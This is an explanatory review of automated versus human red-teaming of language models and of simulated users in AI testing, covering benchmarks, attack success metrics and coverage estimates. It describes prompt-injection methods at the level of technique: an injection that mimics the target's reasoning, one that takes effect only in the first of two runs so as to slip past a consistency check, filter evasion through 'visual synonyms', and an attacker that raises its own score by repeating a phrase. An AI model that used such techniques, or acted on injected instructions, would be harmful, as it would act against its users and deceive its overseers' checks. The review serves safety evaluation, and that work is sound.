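# Replacing human red-teamers and user-study participants with simulated people

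## What do people do in AI testing, and what does it mean to simulate them?

Companies that build AI systems test them with people, and increasingly with programs that play people. The program is usually a language model, a system that can hold a conversation because it was trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. A developer can instruct one language model to attack another, pose as a customer with a missing parcel, rate an answer, or fill in a questionnaire as a retired teacher might. Developers used to recruit people for all of these jobs.

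Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested a customer-service agent with both real and simulated customers. The agent was a language model with access to the records of an airline or a shop. The researchers recruited 451 people through the crowd-work platform Prolific and gave each a written errand, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Each person typed messages to the agent until the conversation ended, then answered a survey about whether the agent had done the job, how much effort it took to get answers, and whether they would use it again. Three separate groups of people worked through the same 165 errands. The researchers then instructed each of 31 language models to play the customer in those errands, without changing the agent. With most of the general-purpose models as customers, the agent completed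 more errands than it had with people.

The people in that study both behaved as customers and judged the agent. People fill four roles in AI testing, and a simulated person that works well in one may be useless in another.

- The attacker searches for failures. This is red-teaming: deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, so that its developers can fix the failure before others exploit it. The system under test is the target system.
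- The ordinary user supplies realistic behaviour, including the half-remembered order number and the change of mind.
- The judge rates what the system did.
- The subject is the person whose own decisions or wellbeing the study measures, for instance whether a chatbot's advice changed a choice or left someone feeling worse.

One person often fills several roles in AI testing. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to attack chatbots built by the AI company Anthropic. The crowdworkers also acted as judges. At every turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, without being given a definition of "harmful", and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They were research subjects too, because the researchers surveyed them on how the work had affected them. Simulated replacements for these crowdworkers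 would have to fill all three roles.

### How the stand-ins are built

An automated red-teamer is a program that writes attacks, observes the response and tries again. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) describes a simple version. The tester starts with a small pool of prompts that might provoke unsafe answers. An attacking model reads a few of them and writes a new one, the target system answers, and an evaluator scores how unsafe the answer is. The new prompt joins the pool with its score. In the next round, the attacking model is given some of the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts, so that it writes attacks more like the ones that have worked.

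For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), researchers gave one small model 45 sets of red-teaming instructions and collected 100 attacks per set. The attacks failed as first written, so the researchers put them through repeated rounds of refinement. They also had to switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning while it wrote attacks, because it refused when reasoning was on.

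A loop of this kind leaves the attacking model unchanged. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead trained the attacker in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model toward whatever earns a numerical reward, and the researchers divided the work so that the reward could be specific. A language model first wrote a long list of goals, each with its own test of success. One harmless goal was to make the target system urge its user to exercise daily. The attacker then received a goal g and wrote an attack A(g), the target system M replied, and a judge R scored the reply. Training raised the average score, R(M(A(g))), over all the goals.

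For prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, meant to make it act against its user), R was the probability that a judging model answered "yes" when asked whether the attack had met its goal. For unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues averaged that probability with the score of a general moderation classifier. Attackers trained only on success tend to find one trick and repeat it, so they also showed the attacker its own past attempts and gave it an extra reward for attacks that differed from them.

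Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, but they calculate it in two ways. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) divides successful attempts by all attempts, whereas *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) counts the share of test cases in which at least one attempt works. If an attacker tries ten times in each of 100 test cases and succeeds exactly once in each, its success rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per test case.

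A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person using an AI system. It receives a goal and usually a persona prompt, which describes that person's traits, background or manner, and it converses with the system until the task ends. The errands in the opening example came from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks built at the company Sierra. The agent under test has tools for reading and changing a database and a policy document it must follow. The model playing the customer (originally GPT-4) receives its own instruction and the conversation so far, but not a record of what the agent does in the database.

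In one retail task, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also describe Davis as in debt, sad and very brief. The model starts the conversation, the agent replies, and they continue until the model sends a stop signal.

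A program can then do the scoring without a human judge. Yao and colleagues had revised each instruction until only one final database state could satisfy both the customer and the policy, and the program compares the actual final state with that one. In the Davis case, the agent must register the return of the bottle and change nothing else, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so an agent that leaves the database correct but omits a figure scores 0. A score of 1 doesn't guarantee good service. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing the return without first asking for confirmation, and the final database would not show this.

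The simulated customer's wording changes from run to run while the errand stays the same, so a tester can measure how consistently an agent succeeds. Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If an agent succeeded c times in n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c,k) / C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the benchmark averages this over tasks. Six successes in eight trials give 0.75 for k = 1, about 0.54 for k = 2, and zero for k = 8. GPT-4o, the best agent they tried in 2024, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Recruited customers could hardly supply this measurement, because doing the errand once changes how a person does it again.

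The other attraction of simulating people is the price. The simulated customer cost 23 cents per retail task in 2024. Two years earlier, Ganguli and colleagues had paid most of their crowdworkers between $1.50 and $1.90 per conversation, though for a different job.

Yao and colleagues partly checked their simulator by reading 40 failed retail conversations. They traced four failures to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, and the other 36 to the agent. This check could catch faulty instructions, but it could not show whether a person with the same errand would have behaved the same way as the simulated customer.

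Simulated participants, language models that answer in place of people in a study, survey or experiment, are simpler to set up. *Validating language models as study participants*, a post on a statistics blog, describes the usual method, which is to give the model the study's instructions and a persona, such as a demographic description. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, stress that simulating an experiment requires a representative sample of people, whereas the classic Turing test requires a convincing imitation of only one. A simulated judge is simpler still. Zhou and colleagues had language models fill in the same survey about the agent that their human customers had completed.

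### Searching well and resembling people

A successful attack is evidence of a failure, whoever or whatever wrote it. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one attacker model until more than 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply from a chatbot. By then, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". No group of users talks like that, but the offensive replies were real, and developers could use them to repair the chatbot. For this purpose, an automated red-teamer has to be good at searching for failures but doesn't have to resemble a person.

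If an agent books the right flight for a simulated customer, such as a model posing as a traveller, the tester knows only that the agent can serve that model. Zhou and colleagues state the same limit on their own results. Whether the agent can serve real travellers depends on how closely the model matches them in what they leave out, misunderstand and lose patience with. This resemblance matters even more for simulated study participants, because their answers are the whole result of the study.

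Simulated users need to resemble real ones if a red team wants to know how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. Before they trained any attacker, Perez and colleagues had a model write 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of these drew offensive replies from a chatbot. That percentage describes one question-writing model paired with one chatbot, and should not be taken as the rate at which customers would meet offensive language. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence that a chatbot is safe, because it covers only the kinds of attack the program tried, and because the classifier judging the replies can miss harmful ones. For these reasons, Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing.

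Some researchers now measure simulated users' resemblance to real users on its own. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores only the user's side of a conversation, compares it with 795 conversations that had real users, and ignores whether the assistant completed its task.

### From scripted callers to language models

Simulated users are older than language models. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues needed thousands of conversations to train a telephone-style tourist guide and had none, so they simulated the caller in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007). The caller had a goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer, and an agenda, which was a stack of things still to say. If the guide misheard and offered a wine bar, the caller put a correction on top of the stack and said it next, leaving the requests for a name and address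 underneath. Later authors often call this design rule-based, but *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) corrects them, since the agenda is a framework for assigning probabilities to a user's next action, even where developers set those probabilities by hand.

Schatzmann and colleagues trained the guide through conversations with the simulator, then tested it with 40 people, who completed 145 of 160 conversations successfully.

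In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) built a rule-based user simulator for booking cinema tickets, with user goals drawn from 280 labelled conversations. They preferred rules partly because they expected a simulator that learns its behaviour from data to contain errors. An agent trained against it can learn to exploit those errors, they warned, so its success rate may mean little.

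Red-teaming moved to language models in 2022. In February, Perez and colleagues published a study in which one model attacked another and a classifier picked out the failures. Some months later, Ganguli and colleagues published a study of 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. About 50 of those people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so even a large human red team can get most of its attacks from a few members.

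In 2023 Dillion, Tandon and colleagues asked in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* whether and when models might replace the people psychologists study. According to *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, they drew on a correlation between GPT-3.5's moral judgments and people's, but acknowledged that models have trouble representing different populations and the variability of human answers. That summer other researchers made the more modest suggestion that simulated participants could at least generate hypotheses to be confirmed later in people, Axios reported in *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023).

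As of 2026, automated red-teaming is routine at the largest developers. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used automated attackers in training every production model from GPT-5.2 to at least GPT-5.6. Human red-teaming continues alongside it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that the company used manual, automated and mixed methods together, and valued outside experts for their specialist knowledge and independence.

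Simulated users are most widely used in testing agents. Zhou and colleagues call them the dominant approach for evaluations that need a conversation partner, including those in customer service, software engineering and clinical diagnosis. Developers also use them for routine checks after updating an assistant and to generate artificial conversations for training, according to Hathidara and colleagues. Benchmarks have also become more elaborate. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, adds telephone support tasks in which both the customer and the agent can operate tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). *T1-Bench* (2026) tests agents across many service domains with no human present.

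In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) gathered thirteen papers and reports and three commercial products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with simulated ones, in fields from marketing to software engineering. They found speed or scale given as a reason in fourteen of the sixteen, and cost in eight. Ten were in favour of replacement, five were mixed and one was critical. Agnew and colleagues are also critical, objecting that substitution shuts people out of work meant to represent them.

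## Do automated red-teamers succeed more often than people?

An automated red-teamer doesn't need to resemble a person to do its job, so researchers can compare it with human red-teamers by having both attack the same system and counting the successes. In 2024, people easily won one such comparison. In 2025, an automated search came close to the best individual in a public competition. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Automated red-teamers have clearly gained on people at prompt injection, but it is much harder to tell by how much from the published percentages, because each study counted something different.

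### Conversations against single messages

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers try to jailbreak a small model, Llama 3 8B, that is, to get it to produce something its developers had trained it to refuse. Most of the red-teamers had already tested at least three leading models before release. They attacked four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence, and tried to obtain answers to 240 harmful requests from a standard test set. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request and could converse with the model for as many turns as they liked. If the first person only partly succeeded, or a reviewer rejected the result, someone else started from scratch, and up to three people might work on one request.

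Li and colleagues then ran six automated methods on the same requests, and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. They could test both people and automated methods on three of the four defences. People succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of requests, compared with 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% for the six methods combined. On the fourth defence, a proprietary one, people succeeded on 70.4%. Its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but that figure came from their own tests.

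Against two of the four defences, people succeeded on more than 70% of requests while automated attacks had single-digit success rates. The study's results are known mainly through this summary, but it doesn't fit the other two defences. People succeeded on only about half the requests against one, and a single automated method reached 35% against the other.

Each of the six programs also sent only one message, whereas about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues left out an automated method that converses over several turns because its code was not public at the time. Their results therefore don't show how much of the people's success came from ingenuity and how much from longer conversations. Two of the programs did have one advantage, which was that they could read the model's internal values, which the people could not.

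The red-teamers' success also depended on how much time they had. In a further experiment, they tried to recover technical biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. They were not biologists, and they struggled to make progress in half an hour. Given a total of 240 hours, they beat the six programs combined by 25.6 percentage points. Even a single half-hour attempt by a person at each of the 240 requests would take 120 hours per defence. Li and colleagues said human testing costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, and warned readers not to treat the results as a one-to-one comparison.

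### People who write scripts

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones, but the "automated" attackers were people running scripts. The data came from Crucible, a public site where visitors try to trick language models into revealing hidden text or breaking some other rule. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. They could type into a chat window or send messages from their own program. A script might only send hundreds of variations on one idea.

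Mulla and colleagues counted each pairing of a user with a challenge as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they used automation and 47.6% of the rest. Only 347 of roughly 6,600 cases involved automation, and in 187 of those the user also worked by hand. Users solved 76.9% of the cases in which they used scripts alone and 63.1% of those in which they combined scripts with manual work.

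The site did not record who was using a script, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. They labelled a session automated if it contained more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it contained ten or fewer. A trained classifier and two language models helped sort the cases in between. Under these rules, a visitor who sent three messages and left without solving anything counts as a manual failure. Many visitors were casual, and 41% of users never solved anything. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0.

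Users chose when to automate, so the gap of about 22 points doesn't measure the effect of automation. Those who automate are probably more skilled and persistent than the average user, which would inflate the success rate for automation. But people also tend to automate harder challenges, because they have little reason to write a script for one they can solve by hand in two minutes, and this would lower the rate. Comparing users on the same challenge removes some of this second bias. In that comparison, automation did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often based on only a few users.

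The claim about speed is weaker. Mulla and colleagues report that successful manual attacks were 5.2 times faster at the median, but their medians are 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes without, a ratio of about 7.7. They don't explain the difference. Timing also started at a user's first message, so it excluded any time spent writing the script beforehand.

Their examples suggest why a script can help. One automated session got a chatbot to reveal a forbidden database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. On another challenge, a person extracted the hidden text in 12 attempts by recasting the request as a riddle game. These results are useful for comparing people with and without a tool, but they provide little evidence about whether a program could work alone.

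### One search program and 500 contestants

A program did work alone in the next comparison. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set out to show that published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them. They ran both an automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. Both used AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection against AI agents that handle tasks such as messaging and travel booking. In an appendix, they compared the two on the 29 scenarios that both attempted, each of which paired one model with one defence.

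The search worked much like the loop in *Be a Multitude to Itself*, in which a language model writes new attacks from a pool of scored ones. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight attacks, and another model scored each from 1 to 10 for how close it came to succeeding, so that the search could build on near misses. The search stopped after at most 800 queries.

The automated search broke 69% of the 29 scenarios. Each scenario was broken by at least one human contestant, and people generally needed fewer queries than the search. Only three contestants attempted every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, and the search beat the other two.

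The difference between 69% and 75% is about two of the 29 scenarios, which is too few to rank the program below the best person with any confidence. Nasr and colleagues add that contestants spread their effort unevenly, while the search treated every scenario alike. The competition also rewarded short attacks, so contestants who had already succeeded had a reason to keep shortening theirs, whereas the program was searching for any attack that worked.

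This is still the best-matched of the four comparisons, since both sides faced the same scenarios. In October 2025 it suggested that an automated search could perform about as well as a strong individual contestant, but not as well as all the contestants combined. Nasr and colleagues still described human red-teamers as the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence.

### GPT-Red

Nine months later OpenAI published its results for GPT-Red. The search program had used an unmodified general-purpose model, but OpenAI trained GPT-Red specifically to attack. It started with a copy of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another.

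Wallace and colleagues describe a training program that gives a second model, the defender, an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results. The program gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red may alter one thing the defender will read, such as a search result or the body of an email. It tests drafts on the defender, revises them based on its responses, and submits a final version. GPT-Red receives a reward if that version works and stays within the rules. The defender receives one if it resists the attack and finishes its task. The program then adjusts both models and starts again.

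As the defenders learn to resist one trick, GPT-Red has to find another. To keep it from repeating a few tricks, Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more elaborate ones later. The run used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its production models.

For the comparison with people, OpenAI used a competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker has to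 make the assistant mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and showed no sign of it in its reply.

OpenAI built an internal copy of the arena, removed the attacks that people had written, and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1, one of the models in the original competition. In its announcement of 15 July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers on 13%. The announcement does not include the number of scenarios, the number of human red-teamers, the hours they spent or the attempts they made.

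The technical paper helps somewhat, though it describes the comparison differently. Wallace and colleagues refer to an *average* attack success rate and a dataset of attacks that human red-teamers had written. An average over individual attacks is different from the share of scenarios that people managed to break.

The competition's records suggest that the contestants together did better than the 13%. For each model, Dziemian and colleagues kept a sample of up to nine successful attacks per scenario, and the sample for GPT-5.1 contains 109. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so contestants must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios, or 32% of all 41. The real share was probably higher, because GPT-5.1 was included only in the last part of the competition and so is unlikely to have been tested on all 41.

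One possible explanation is that OpenAI ran the stored human attacks on GPT-5.1 and took the average, as it did with a later model. If so, the human figure may partly measure how well attacks on one model carry over to another, since only 109 of the 2,679 attacks in the arena's benchmark came from successes against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues do not make clear whether OpenAI used this method for GPT-5.1.

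Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without the attack training. When it wrote one attack per scenario and could not test it first, it did about as well as the human attacks. When it could test drafts on the target and revise them, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. So part of the gap between 84% and 13% comes from practising on the target, which also helps a model with no special training.

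Contestants in the arena could also practise, since they saw the agent's response to each attempt and decided when to submit one for judging. But GPT-Red's testing tool can return more information than the contestants' web page did, including judges' feedback on a draft and the probabilities the target assigned to its own words. It can also run many variants from a script.

### What each percentage counts

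In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide when two attack success rates can be compared. They treat a reported rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on three choices: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker draws from, and the conditions of the attack, such as time, information and number of tries. If two studies make different choices, they estimate different probabilities, and a larger sample won't make their rates comparable. The researchers liken this to a medical trial that compares the two-year survival rate under a new drug with the three-year rate under the old one.

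Even when the choices match, each rate still has to be a valid measurement. A study's judge, whether a person or a program, only approximates the researchers' definition of success.

The four comparisons made these choices differently, often for the two sides of the same study.

| Study | Human side | Automated side | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to three people in turn, 30 minutes each, in conversation | Any of six methods, one message per attack | Llama 3 8B with four defences |
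| Mulla and colleagues | Users working by hand for as long as they liked | Users running scripts, often with manual work as well | Various models behind 30 puzzles |
| Nasr and colleagues | All contestants pooled, or one individual | One run of up to 800 queries per scenario | Several models, most with added defences |
| Wallace and colleagues | Attacks from a competition, effort not stated | A trained attacker that can test drafts on the target | GPT-5.1 |

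Success rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are measured per attempt or per scenario. In the arena, contestants' attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, but they broke 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two figures were 8.5% and 100%. A developer needs the rate per attempt to know how often an attack gets through, and the rate per scenario to know whether a determined attacker will eventually find a way in.

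Pooling people has a similar effect. If n people each have an independent probability p of breaking a scenario, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1 and n = 50, the chance that everyone fails is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so the group succeeds about 99.5% of the time. A researcher could truthfully report the success rate of these 50 people as 10% or as 99.5%.

Real contestants are not independent in this way, because they borrow one another's tricks and nearly everyone fails on some scenarios. If the 10% were an average of 20% on half the scenarios and zero on the other half, 50 people together would break only half of them. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. Independent attempts with a 0.5% chance each would then have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but contestants actually broke 35%.

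Pooling attempts can help a program too. Nasr and colleagues ran their search once on each scenario. If its failures had all been bad luck, a second independent run would have raised its score from 69% to about 90%. Some of the failures were surely harder to reverse than that, but the researchers saw large differences between runs and expected that repeating the search would help significantly. Their crowd had hundreds of chances where the program had one, so the gap between 100% and 69% is weak evidence of how a typical contestant compares with the program.

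The human success rate in the two prompt-injection studies was 100% in October 2025 and 13% in July 2026. The 100% is for a crowd as a whole, while the 13% appears to be an average over individual attacks, on different scenarios and a different set of targets. The lower figure therefore does not mean that people became worse at attacking.

Skill and cost are even harder to equalise. An average over an open competition includes beginners, and the 50 most active users in the arena accounted for about 88% of the activity. A company deciding whether to replace its professional red team would learn more from the top performers' results than from the average. An equal number of attempts also doesn't mean equal effort. A person may think for ten minutes before sending one message, while a program can send hundreds in that time for very little money. But GPT-Red's low cost per attack comes after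 a training run that few organisations could afford.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The evidence supports a real advance in automated prompt injection. In 2025, the best automated search in a direct comparison did about as well as a strong contestant. By mid-2026, a trained attacker found working attacks in most scenarios of a human competition that it had not trained on, and an untrained model with access to the target also beat the human figure. Doubts about the 13% human figure make the size of GPT-Red's lead uncertain, but they don't affect its own 84% success rate.

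GPT-Red has also worked outside a benchmark. OpenAI let it practise on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, then had it attack the real agent. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. No human red-teamers attempted the same goals for comparison, but the attack shows that skill gained in simulation can carry over to a working system.

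In all of these tests, someone had already chosen the scenario, the attacker's goal and where to place the attack. With those choices made, an automated red-teamer can now do much of the work that contestants did in the arena, and probably more of it per day. The published figures don't show that it would beat a team of professionals with the same access to the target and several weeks to work. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, and that people may find kinds of attack it would not try.

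The advantage also depends on the target. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and in the copied arena GPT-Red's average success per attempt against that model fell below 4%. The stored human attacks all failed, but people had written them in 2025 for older models, and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6. Their failure shows that the model resists old attacks, but not whether people writing new ones would now do better than GPT-Red. A developer would most want that comparison after training a model to resist one particular attacker.

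There is less reason to extend the result to other failures. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people only on prompt injection, and they report that it has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that unfold over several turns, and jailbreaks. Li and colleagues tested the last two in 2024, when people were far ahead. That gap has narrowed as well. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), citing work by Kritz and colleagues, reports that the most capable model attackers perform about as well as experienced human red-teamers at jailbreaks. This is a more modest claim than the one OpenAI makes for prompt injection.

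Prompt injection may suit automation better than most kinds of failure. A program can usually check whether an agent sent a file or changed a price, so an automated attacker can train on huge numbers of trials with a reliable reward. Whether advice would harm the person who receives it is much harder to score, and attackers learn to exploit a poor score. Even on the simple task of making a model print a set phrase, one of the attackers trained by Nasr and colleagues found that repeating the phrase many times raised its score, although this revealed nothing useful about the defence.

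## Do people find failures that automated red-teamers miss?

A program that breaks a chatbot 400 times with the same trick has a high success rate but has found only one weakness. Developers therefore also need to know a test's coverage, which is the share of a system's distinct kinds of failure that the test has found. People have found kinds of failure that no automated red-teamer was looking for, and automated red-teamers have recently found attacks that were new to their own developers. It is harder to say how much each misses, because the main comparisons count failures without checking how many both found.

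### How coverage grows

Suppose each attempt on a system has a chance p_i of exposing a failure of kind i. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts exposes one is 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. The expected number of distinct kinds found is the sum of these chances over all i.

The formula comes from usability testing, in which researchers watch people use a product to find faults in its design. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer introduced a simpler version in 1993 that uses the same average chance of being found for every fault. They put that chance at about 31% per test user, so five users would find about 84% of the faults.

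Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 50 kinds of failure. An automated red-teamer has a 1% chance per attempt of finding each of 40 kinds, and can never find the other 10. People can find all 50, but have only a 0.4% chance per attempt of finding each. If an attempt exposes at most one failure, the success rate per attempt is the sum of these chances, which is 40% for the automated red-teamer and 20% for people.

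After 100 attempts each, the program has found about 25 kinds of failure and people have found about 17. People overtake it after roughly 380 attempts. After 1,000, the program has found all 40 kinds it can find and people have found about 49, although the program still succeeds twice as often.

A program could cheaply make many more attempts, but in this example it would still find only 40 kinds of failure after a million, while 100 human attempts would be expected to find about three of the ten kinds it can't reach. Real attackers also learn, so their chances change. An attacker that learns to repeat a single trick succeeds more often but doesn't find more kinds of failure.

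### Estimating what both testers missed

In practice nobody knows that the total is 50. Ecologists counting fish in a lake have the same problem, and they solve it with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) cites this wildlife research.

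Suppose one tester finds *a* kinds of failure, another finds *b*, and *m* kinds appear on both lists. If the testers work independently, the estimated total number of kinds is *a* × *b* / *m*. For example, if an automated red-teamer has found 20 kinds of failure in the chatbot above and people have found 25, with 10 in common, the estimate is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50, which is correct. Together they have found 35 kinds, so about 15 remain unfound.

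Suppose a second program with the same blind spots replaces the people. Each program finds 20 of the 40 kinds of failure it can reach, with about 10 in common, so the estimate is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. This leaves out the ten kinds that neither program can find. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever both testers find the same failures easy, because this increases the overlap. Two attackers built from similar language models are likely to have this problem. A person and a program may share fewer blind spots, but people also try the obvious things first.

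The calculation also depends on how someone decides whether two failures are of the same kind. If every new wording of a trick counts as a separate failure, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total grows.

### Failures that nobody had listed

In OpenAI's account of its external red-teaming, Ahmad and colleagues report that people testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Nobody had to trick the model into doing this. An automated red-teamer that works from a list of goals would have tested for it only if a person or model had put voice imitation on the list, and a judge that read only transcripts would have missed it.

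Outside testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that they could get past its filter for sexual content with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI then strengthened the filter before releasing the system. Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers especially useful when a product is so new that nobody knows what a good benchmark for it would measure. OpenAI often gives these testers open-ended instructions for exploratory work.

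These examples come from a developer describing its own successes, and Ahmad and colleagues do not report an automated search of the same systems for comparison. The examples show that people can find unlisted failures, but not that a program would have missed them.

More general evidence comes from the developers of automated red-teamers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledged that such programs often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. It also announced the work by Beutel and colleagues, who tried to correct this problem by adding a reward for unfamiliar attacks. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) also found that automated methods struggled to produce varied attacks. Its researchers instead collected attacks from the public through an online game in which players try to get a password out of a language model.

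The comparison by Nasr and colleagues is more direct, since the contestants together broke nine scenarios that the search program missed. But breaking more scenarios doesn't necessarily mean finding new kinds of failure, and the program ran only once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues concluded that developers could not yet rely entirely on automated methods to expose every vulnerability.

### New attacks found by programs

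Automated red-teamers can now find attacks that people haven't taught them. During its training, GPT-Red began to write text that imitated the target system's step-by-step reasoning. The target then treated the planted instructions as conclusions it had already reached, and acted on them. The attack worked on a wide range of models. Wallace and colleagues say it was new when GPT-Red found it, although other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. OpenAI has also reported that internal automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injection against its Atlas browser agent, which led the company to issue a security update.

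The variety of attacks depended heavily on how OpenAI trained the attacker. In early experiments with a single defending model, attackers often settled on a narrow set of strategies. In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine different defenders, then tried each attack that had worked on one defender against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had found weaknesses specific to each model.

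Less heavily trained systems can be inventive too. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an agent that proposes its own types of attack. One type, based on cultural references, succeeded more often than several that people had designed. Nasr and colleagues' search program often used familiar techniques, but it adapted when they gave it a description of how a particular defence worked. That defence runs an agent a second time with a harmless request and checks whether it takes the same actions. The program soon wrote an injection that took effect only in the first run.

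This is a considerable advance on earlier automation. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that assembled attacks from known techniques. It could rediscover or improve on some expert attacks that its developers had left out, but they called its range "inherently incomplete" and expected experts to keep designing new types. A language model can write any text, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of components.

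A new attack can still cause a known kind of failure. GPT-Red found an unfamiliar way to make an agent leak data, but OpenAI had already chosen leaking data as the goal. The people who heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice identified a harm that nobody had yet listed as a goal. Published evidence that programs can be original is mostly about methods of attack, where a program can test thousands of ideas against a fixed goal. There is much less evidence that programs can recognise an unexpected harm.

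### Forty-seven failures against twelve

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how many failures a program and human experts found in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The program found 47 vulnerabilities that experts then validated, while three AI safety experts working by hand found 12.

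The program started from a curated set of prompts in six categories, such as disclosing private information and deliberately underperforming on a test. It rewrote the prompts repeatedly and kept versions that scored well or added variety. It found more vulnerabilities than the experts in every category, including one where it found five and the experts found none. Wei and colleagues classed 12 of the 47 vulnerabilities as new, meaning these differed from the starting prompts, public benchmarks and known attacks.

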